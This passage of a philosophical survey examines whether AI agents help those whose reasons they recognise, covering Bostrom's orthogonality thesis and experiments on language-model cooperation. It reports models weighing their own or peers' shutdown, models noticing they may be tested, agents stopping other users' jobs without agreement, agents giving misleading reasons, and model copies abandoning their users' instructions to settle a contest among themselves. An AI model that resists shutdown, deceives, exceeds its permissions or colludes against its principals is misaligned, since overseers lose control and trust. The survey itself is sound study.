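Other accounts require more of an agent. Nagel's early argument applies only to an agent that can think of itself as one among others who are equally real. His later view bases many of the reasons that everyone shares on pain. A program that felt nothing could not give others those reasons, though its principal could. For Korsgaard, agents must reflect on their reasons, and for Gewirth, they must act voluntarily for purposes they consider good. Darwall requires that they be able to hold themselves to a demand and blame themselves for ignoring it. Gilbert requires that they openly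 express their readiness to be committed together. If a program that agrees to a plan is only passing on its principal's consent, the joint commitment is probably between the principals.

Gauthier's account seems the easiest for AI agents to satisfy. It requires goals that others can help or hinder, and a disposition to keep fair bargains with those who will keep them too. Chai and Railton similarly argue that AI agents will need rules against coercion and deception for much the same reasons as people, because almost any goal is easier to pursue with freedom, security and resources. They add that the law already holds companies to such rules without supposing that a company has a unified mind or moral emotions. If a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people, dominated everyone, it would worry other AI agents as much as it would worry human beings.

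That gives the weaker agents a reason to combine, but gives the dominant agent no reason to join them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls expected cooperation among people who are roughly equal in power and need one another. A system that can easily copy itself and run indefinitely may not need anyone else.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, considers what participants in a conversation owe each other. A cooperative speaker lets her partner's purpose guide what she says. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, and argues that anyone who benefits from it without returning it is mooching. If language models had such respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari thinks we don't owe them this, and concludes that the models of early 2025 were not cooperative speakers. Someone less sure what we owe language models could accept the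 principle about mooching and leave the conclusion open. But if Almotahari is right, two programs may exchange accurate answers without owing each other anything.

### Artificial persons

In Rawls's political conception, a person is anyone who has two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what would make one's own life go well. An agent with only the first power would have no ends to advance by cooperating, and an agent with only the second would not see that other people's claims have any force of their own.

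Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Rawls required citizens to act from fair terms, and not merely in line with them, because he wanted to exclude those who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this requires a commitment that survives changes of circumstance, whatever it feels like. Researchers could test an AI system for such a commitment by placing it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority in a simulated vote, although a system that recognised the test might behave differently outside it. An artist's conception of the good may be devotion to her work, whether or not she is happy. If her conception need not mention feelings, a system without feelings might have a conception of the good too.

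Sentientists, who base moral status on sentience, object that this ignores whether the system can suffer, which they consider the most important question. They may add that nothing is good or bad for a program that can write an essay about its own good, just as nothing is good or bad for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that some theories of welfare count achievement or knowledge as good for someone regardless of what they feel. They also think it is paternalistic to tell an agent that its ends cannot be good for it when it can state and revise them.

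They add two examples. In the first, a system with both moral powers but no sentience receives an upgrade that makes it as dimly sentient as a shrimp. On a view that requires both the powers and sentience, the upgrade immediately raises its moral status from that of a chair to that of a full citizen, though it reasons and acts exactly as before. In the second, systems with the powers but no sentience have worked alongside people and followed all the rules, and the people then refuse them any share of the proceeds because the systems feel nothing.

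The shrimp example is weaker than it looks, because a small addition can complete a set of conditions, as when the last signature on a contract makes the whole agreement binding. The example about shared work is more troubling, but a sentientist will say that nobody has been cheated. The underlying disagreement is about whether anything can matter to a being that feels nothing. Kantians, who value people as beings who set their own ends, can accept that possibility more easily than someone who starts from the badness of pain.

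Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system has the two powers, or that the powers will appear unless developers deliberately build them in. In their view, language models can discuss moral theories at graduate level, but their conduct is too inconsistent, and it is still fanciful to suppose that one could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime.

A future system that had both powers could make valid claims and seek fair terms on its own behalf. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect those terms to differ from ours, since it is unclear how many votes a citizen should have if it can split into copies and merge again. A claim to fair terms is narrower than a claim to help with every goal. An artificial person looking for the organ-builder's records could complain if another agent lied to it, but it would need a further argument, such as Scanlon's, to complain that the agent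 said nothing. Its claim to fair terms would come from its two powers, whether or not anybody understood its interest in organs.

### Whether understanding reasons makes an agent moral

An AI system might understand everyone's reasons better than any human does and still not care about them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could know exactly why people want to go on living and use that knowledge to remove them as obstacles.

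Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. His paperclip-maker resembles Street's Caligula, who understands his victims' reasons without sharing them. But if Kant or Gewirth is right, a system that reasoned well enough would see that it owes other agents respect.

Bostrom's thesis could be true even if the Kantians are right, because he defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still plan very well. A paperclip-making AI that contradicted itself by Gewirth's standards would keep making paperclips. A system can also check Gewirth's argument without caring about anyone's rights, as the proof-checking program Isabelle did when it verified a formal version.

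A more direct argument against Bostrom's thesis comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. People can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

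In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the premise that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% towards the premise that moral judgement is linked to motivation. Dung answers that the second premise is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, philosophers who accept this premise will say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung notes is not comforting.

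Häggström has argued both for and against Bostrom's thesis. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that the right combination of moral truth, knowledge and motivation would lead the paperclip-maker to abandon its goal. He also admits that one of his arguments was slightly circular, because it assumed that a machine could keep such a goal whatever it learned.

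Dung's answer does not settle whether intelligence and moral concern tend to develop together. Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Dung objects that in reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect whatever reward its programmers specify. Some systems have become expert at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles, which nobody wanted them to do. Dung leaves open whether every sort of reward could also produce the broad competence that real-world tasks require.

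The dispute has continued in 2026. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved in organisms that had to survive and flourish. What they learned depended on what they needed, so their intelligence was never separate from their values. That is plausible for organisms, but a wolf's intelligence serves the wolf's needs, not the sheep's. Chai and Railton add that AI agents learn from human data without the long selection that favoured sociable people. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett side with Bostrom and warn against an unspoken assumption that better performance will bring better morals.

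*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) recommends giving AI agents Kant's principle of universal law as an axiom, partly because nobody can validly infer what ought to happen from data about what does happen. This concedes a good deal to Hume. Kant thought that the principle came from reason itself, but under this proposal engineers install it instead of relying on intelligence to discover it.

Pressure from other agents could also change a system's goals. Bostrom notes that a system might lose profitable deals because nobody trusts it to keep its commitments. It could then make keeping them a final goal and let others verify the change. In Gauthier's terms, this would make exploiters easier to tell from cooperators. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses examples to argue that some pairings of intelligence and goal are unstable in some environments,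 though they may be possible in others. A system that changed its goals for this reason would be responding to how others treat it, without necessarily finding their reasons convincing.

### Acting for somebody else

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to sell her piano for as much as it can get. The buyer's agent explains that the buyer is a music teacher with little money. The seller's agent may understand perfectly why he wants a low price, but if it drops the price by £500 out of regard for his reasons, it is being generous with her money.

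An AI agent's position resembles a lawyer's. The lawyer who defended the cheated man's former partner may have understood the cheated man's case better than he did himself. She owed him honesty, so she could not lie to him or forge a receipt, but she did not owe him help in winning, because she had a duty to her client. She could accept this without thinking the cheated man's reasons any weaker than her client's.

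Understanding the other side can still benefit both principals, as in the petrol-station experiment. The piano seller's agent might discover that the teacher would pay more if he could pay monthly. It could also tell him which entrance to use, since the seller loses nothing by this. But it should ask her before giving up anything that matters to her.

Principals cannot escape their own duties by delegating. If the archivist ought to tell the restorer where the records are, her agent should not assume that loyalty requires silence just because nobody told it to share the location. If it doesn't know whether the location is confidential, the sensible course is to ask her. Loyalty has limits too. Chai and Railton argue that the world would be no safer if capable AI agents were wholly under the control of malicious users, and that such agents need some ability to judge for themselves. If the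 avenger asked his agent to find his former partner's address so that he could burn down the house, the agent should refuse, as a lawyer should.

The comparison with lawyers is imperfect. Lawyers usually work under a judge, often with a professional opponent, and can resign. A person with a cheap AI agent may face a company with a much better one and no judge. Chai and Railton expect that in the near term either the producer or the user of an AI agent will be responsible for what it does, not the agent.

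They also imagine a future in which people bid for especially capable assistants by offering them resources to pursue the assistants' own ends. An assistant that accepted would have reasons of its own, and some of them might be reasons to act against its principal's interests. Reciprocity between agents could then become a form of corruption. If the two agents in the piano sale regularly did each other favours at their principals' expense, each would further the other's goals, and both principals would have grounds to complain.

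### What each position predicts

Theories of what agents ought to do predict behaviour only on the assumption that the agents meet a theory's conditions and act on the reasons it gives them. With that assumption, the positions lead one to expect four patterns:

- Help regardless of return. Nagel's early view, Kant's and Scanlon's would all lead an agent to help a stranger that it will never meet again, at least when this is easy. On Nagel's view, it should help more readily once it sees that the stranger has good reason to pursue the goal. On Kant's, it should help with permissible goals even if it sees little point in them.
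- Help only where return is likely. A purely self-interested agent should stop helping when it knows that an exchange is about to end. Gauthier's constrained maximiser should keep a fair bargain to the last round, but only with partners it expects to do the same. An agent with Becker's virtue of reciprocity should repay past help even if it expects nothing more.
- Help only in joint tasks. On Bratman's account, an agent should support its partner while both intend to finish the task together, and may stop once it drops that intention. On Gilbert's, it should ask to be released before it leaves. Neither account leads one to expect help for an agent outside the task.
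- Accurate modelling without help. If Hume and Bostrom are right, an agent with no concern for others could become steadily better at predicting them without becoming any more helpful.

To tell these patterns apart, observers could give an agent a fuller account of another's reasons while keeping the expected return, the task and the principal's instructions the same. If the agent then helped more, recognition would have changed its behaviour. A Humean could still say that training had given the agent a concern for others, and that the fuller account had shown it where that concern applied.

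## Experiments on whether AI agents help those they recognise

Researchers have begun to test why AI agents help one another, mostly by varying who the other agent is and what the helper can expect in return. They have seldom varied how well the helper understands the other agent's reasons, so their results are more direct evidence about concern and self-interest than about recognition.

### Concern or expected return

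Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, gave three language models a fictional economy to live in. Each model read that it was one of many on a platform, that it earned credits by completing tasks, and that upkeep cost it 10 credits a round. If its balance fell below zero, it would shut down permanently. It could put spare credits towards whatever goals it preferred. The model then chose between two packages, each of which set out what it and a counterpart would receive:

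| At stake | Package that favours the counterpart | Package that favours the model |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Counterpart gets 40 credits | Model gets an amount that the researchers vary |
| The model's survival | Counterpart gets 10,000 credits and the model shuts down | Model gets the 1 credit it needs to survive |
| The counterpart's survival | Counterpart gets the 1 credit it needs to survive | Model gets 100 credits and the counterpart shuts down |
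| Tasks, at equal pay | Counterpart gets more of the work that the model prefers | Model keeps that work |

The researchers described the counterpart in seven ways. Two were the model's own "continuation" and a "fork" of it, both with the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and the same text in view. The others were another instance of the same model with a different history, a different model, a different model with similar goals, one with similar capabilities, and one from an unknown family that had mostly spent its surplus on video games.

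A model that gives credits away may care about the recipient or may expect something back. To separate these motives, Perrault and Wilder also varied who would learn of the choice. In the basic setting, the counterpart never learned of it. In a second setting, future counterparts could see every choice, so a model that became more generous there was probably protecting its reputation. When two counterparts could be equally useful to a model, usefulness could not explain any difference in how it treated them. Preferred work was a further check because, unlike credits, it has little use apart from the work itself. But when a model favoured a counterpart with similar goals, it might have cared more about that counterpart or expected the credits to serve the model's own goals.

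In the basic setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as a credit for itself, and valued credits for other counterparts less. It usually accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other counterpart, even its fork. The descriptions of these two differed only in the word "continuation" or "fork", so Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol had a concern for its continuation that did not depend on getting anything in return.

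That may not be concern for another agent, though. Sol was also willing to let its continuation shut down for 100 credits, as if it cared only about the total. If Sol treated its continuation as itself, its behaviour was closer to prudence than to altruism, like moving money between one's own bank accounts.

Sol's treatment of less similar models fits the prediction that agents help where they can expect a return. When choices were public, Sol valued these models' credits more and gave up more of its preferred work, but it was no more willing to spare a counterpart from shutdown. In a third setting, the researchers told the models that they were in a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its average credits over many runs. Sol then became much less generous, even to copies of itself, although copies that helped one another could all have scored better.

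GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved similarly but showed some concern for every kind of counterpart. It kept counterparts from shutting down about as often when its choices were private as when they were public, so reputation does not explain why it spared them. However, it gave more credits and preferred work to less similar models when its choices were public.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was much more generous. In the basic setting it valued nearly every counterpart's credits about as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown for the counterpart's gain, and refused to let the counterpart shut down for 100 credits. It also nearly always took a less varied set of tasks so that the counterpart could have a more varied one. Publicity made little difference. Fable favoured its continuation and its fork over others only in the evaluation setting. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as a strategy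 of backing the models most likely to choose as it did.

Fable's private choices are the clearest case of cooperation in these experiments, because it gave something up for another's benefit with no prospect of return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented in 2026, also found that models sometimes act to protect other models without being instructed to. But Fable did not need to recognise anyone's reasons. Most of the descriptions did not mention what the counterpart wanted, and a model that gave away its preferred tasks had to assume that the other would like them too. Helping on that basis is closer to Kant's reason for helping others than to Nagel's early one.

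The main exception was the counterpart that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down, whether or not the choice was public. Fable's concern for others therefore seems to depend partly on what they do with their resources, which Korsgaard would consider a failure of respect. Someone who thinks that only worthwhile goals create obligations might approve, though trading an agent's survival for 100 credits is a harsh response to a trivial hobby. The description also put the video-game player in an "unknown family", so the hobby may not explain the whole difference.

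### How much the framing matters

Perrault and Wilder warn that the framing of a task, and the role it suggests to a model, can dramatically change what current models do. They do not expect results from such a simple simulation to reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. *More at Stake* (2026) reports an example from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models in the study cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the players' reasons, so a settled disposition to help should not depend on the scale of the payoffs.

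A model may also be giving the researchers what it thinks they want. GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be a test, or otherwise artificial, in 19% of its responses in the basic setting. Fable did so in 4%, and Sol in 4 of 400 responses across all settings. Even when the researchers told the models they were in an evaluation, GLM mentioned it in fewer than half of its responses, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one.

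Models' explanations are an incomplete guide to their motives. Most of GLM's extra generosity in public came in responses where it gave reputation or reciprocity as a reason. The researchers could see only summaries of Sol's reasoning, and several of its changes in behaviour hardly appeared in them. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it is better to study choices alongside explanations than to rely on either alone. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions, because developers will want agents that deal consistently with others.

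### Superrationality

A selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate with another that thinks as it does. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, argued in the 1980s that the usual case for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma fails when the players know they reason alike. Both will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each. A player who wants only points for herself should therefore cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

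The argument is controversial because one prisoner's choice does not cause the other's. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what her choice causes, so she should still defect. Cooperating can be the right choice under evidential decision theory, because she can treat her choice as evidence of what the other will do.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to players who are only partly alike. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers changing hers. Let *b* be the chance that the other makes the same change. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, given this chance, she cannot expect to gain from any change. When *b* is 0, the other player does not change strategy, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, she compares only outcomes in which both do the same.

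With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to outright defection gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 with probability 1 − *b*, an average of 5 − 4*b*. Cooperating gives her 3, so she gains nothing on average by switching when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*b*, that is, when *b* is at least 1/2.

She could also randomise, defecting with some chance *e* and otherwise cooperating. The other player then defects with chance *be*, and her average is

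3(1 − *e*)(1 − *be*) + 5*e*(1 − *be*) + *be*² = 3 + *e*(2 − 3*b* − *be*).

She gains whenever 2 − 3*b* − *be* is greater than 0. If *b* is at least 2/3, she can't gain from any randomised switch either. If *b* is smaller, she gains when *e* is small enough. At *b* = 0.6, for example, always defecting would average 2.6, but defecting one time in ten would average 3.014, because two players who each defect occasionally seldom do so together.

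Where Gauthier's condition depends on how well players detect a cooperative disposition, this one depends on how far their decisions move together.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting gains one point whatever the other agent does, so both thresholds are 1/2. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They collected ten answers for each setting.

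With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

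Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning behind these choices. It classified individual gain as an important consideration for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of a model's answers, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. The models' choices fit this account. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, which lowered the threshold to 20%, three of the five models they retested reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

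In this game, "cooperate" is the name of a move. A model that chooses it only because it expects the other player to do the same shows coherence. The researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, so the result does not show that the models would be selfish without that instruction.

The experiment also helps to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of understanding another agent's reasons. At every score, a model could see that the other agent wanted points and had good reason to want them. The models that changed their choices did so because they came to expect different behaviour from the other agent, not because they learned anything new about its goal.

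Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to a high score even when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses. Three models sometimes cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers described the same information as a percentage of difference, Haiku stopped cooperating. A superrational player has no reason to cooperate because of a number that contains no information about how the other player will choose, so these models seem to have been responding partly to the suggestion of closeness. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

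### Copies and strangers

A model might also favour a copy of itself out of something like family feeling. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated this from shared reasoning in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Their apparent loyalty to copies came from expecting both to choose alike. This again suggests coherence, and it counts against the idea that models help their own kind because they recognise them. Perrault and Wilder's results for Sol are harder to reconcile with this, because Sol treated its continuation and its fork so differently.

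*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), an earlier study, found that what models were told about the other player's identity had no consistent effect on how they played. The models played a public goods game of twenty rounds. In each round, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player who contributed a point got only 0.8 back, but the other player also got 0.8. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent", and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

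Three of the four models contributed less to a supposed copy when told to put collective welfare first, and more when told to maximise their own payoff, with differences of up to about 4 points out of 10. The differences shrank with reworded instructions and fewer reminders of the opponent's name, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally gave less to a supposed copy whatever their instructions. In a third version, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour mutual benefit, gave up to 2.5 points more when told the others were copies.

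This study cannot distinguish cooperation from coherence. The models played the game over repeated rounds, so a generous player might have been hoping for generosity in return, and the models seldom mentioned the opponent's identity when they explained their contributions. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were thinking about an opponent with abilities like their own, which could encourage either trust or wariness. Many of the comparisons were not statistically significant.

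Thinking alike can even make it harder for agents to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The agents had identical instructions and could not see one another's choices. If they all went to the larger service after learning of a success there, they completed six jobs and left the smaller service idle. If each had instead chosen the larger service with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Each agent could predict the others perfectly and still choose badly, because the task required them to make different choices.

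### Agents that serve different people

In most of these games, the agents don't act on anyone's behalf. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each acted for a different person but drew on the same resource. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. The people's requests competed but left room for useful compromises.

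In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. Even when the agents could send messages, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved only 30% of the best plan's value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 12% and 32%. Much of the shortfall came from agents doing nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own, to direct the others according to the value of their work, raised the scores of Claude teams of every size.

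Some agents treated one another's projects as obstacles. GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than comparable runs without it, so Opus 5's restraint may have reduced the group's total. This restraint resembles the respect for other people's projects that Wallace and Schmidtz describe, but it could equally come from a habit of caution about other users' files, and the results don't show which.

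Another setting comes closer to testing recognition. Agents acting for four or more people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Teams honoured the request about half as often as a coordinator did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. It honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in view and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

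Paliskara and colleagues then reran the Claude teams' failures, this time blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. The agents helped more once they knew what someone else's principal wanted, although nobody had offered them anything further in return. This is good evidence of cooperation, but the agents were working on a joint task, where Bratman's account also predicts help. The messages also contained requests, so the agents may have helped because they were asked, rather than because they saw why the request made sense.

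Agents sometimes knew about an urgent need but failed to meet it. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to book an urgent appointment on a full calendar, which meant moving somebody else's routine one. In 57% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, the agent handling the case had all the facts. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. A firm rule to book the same day, with instructions to follow through, raised the Opus 5 teams' overall success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents had understood the urgency but needed to know what to do about it. Since each agent was serving its own patient, the result is better evidence about acting on a reason than about helping a stranger.

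Agents may also prevent others from recognising their reasons. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which two employees each had a serious private reason to avoid working with the same colleague. One of the two had to work with that colleague, and neither employee's agent knew that the other employee had the same reason. The agents often refused to give way, and most runs ended with the work unassigned. Of the 135 agents that were built on openly available models and pursued their employee's preference, 107 gave a false or misleading reason for it. Agents sometimes offered each other support, but Taraz and colleagues point out that this can be strategic. If an agent cannot disclose why its principal wants something, other agents cannot accurately recognise the reason, even if they are willing to help.

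The LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes Anthropic's tests of several copies of its model Mythos 5 that had incompatible goals for a shared codebase. The agents eventually realised that the others were not hostile and agreed to a contest over whose version performed best. The losers then handed over the code. They kept a bargain that went against them, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser would, and this is cooperation even if they cared nothing for the winner's goal. But they also abandoned their users' original instructions, which disadvantaged people who had not agreed to the contest.
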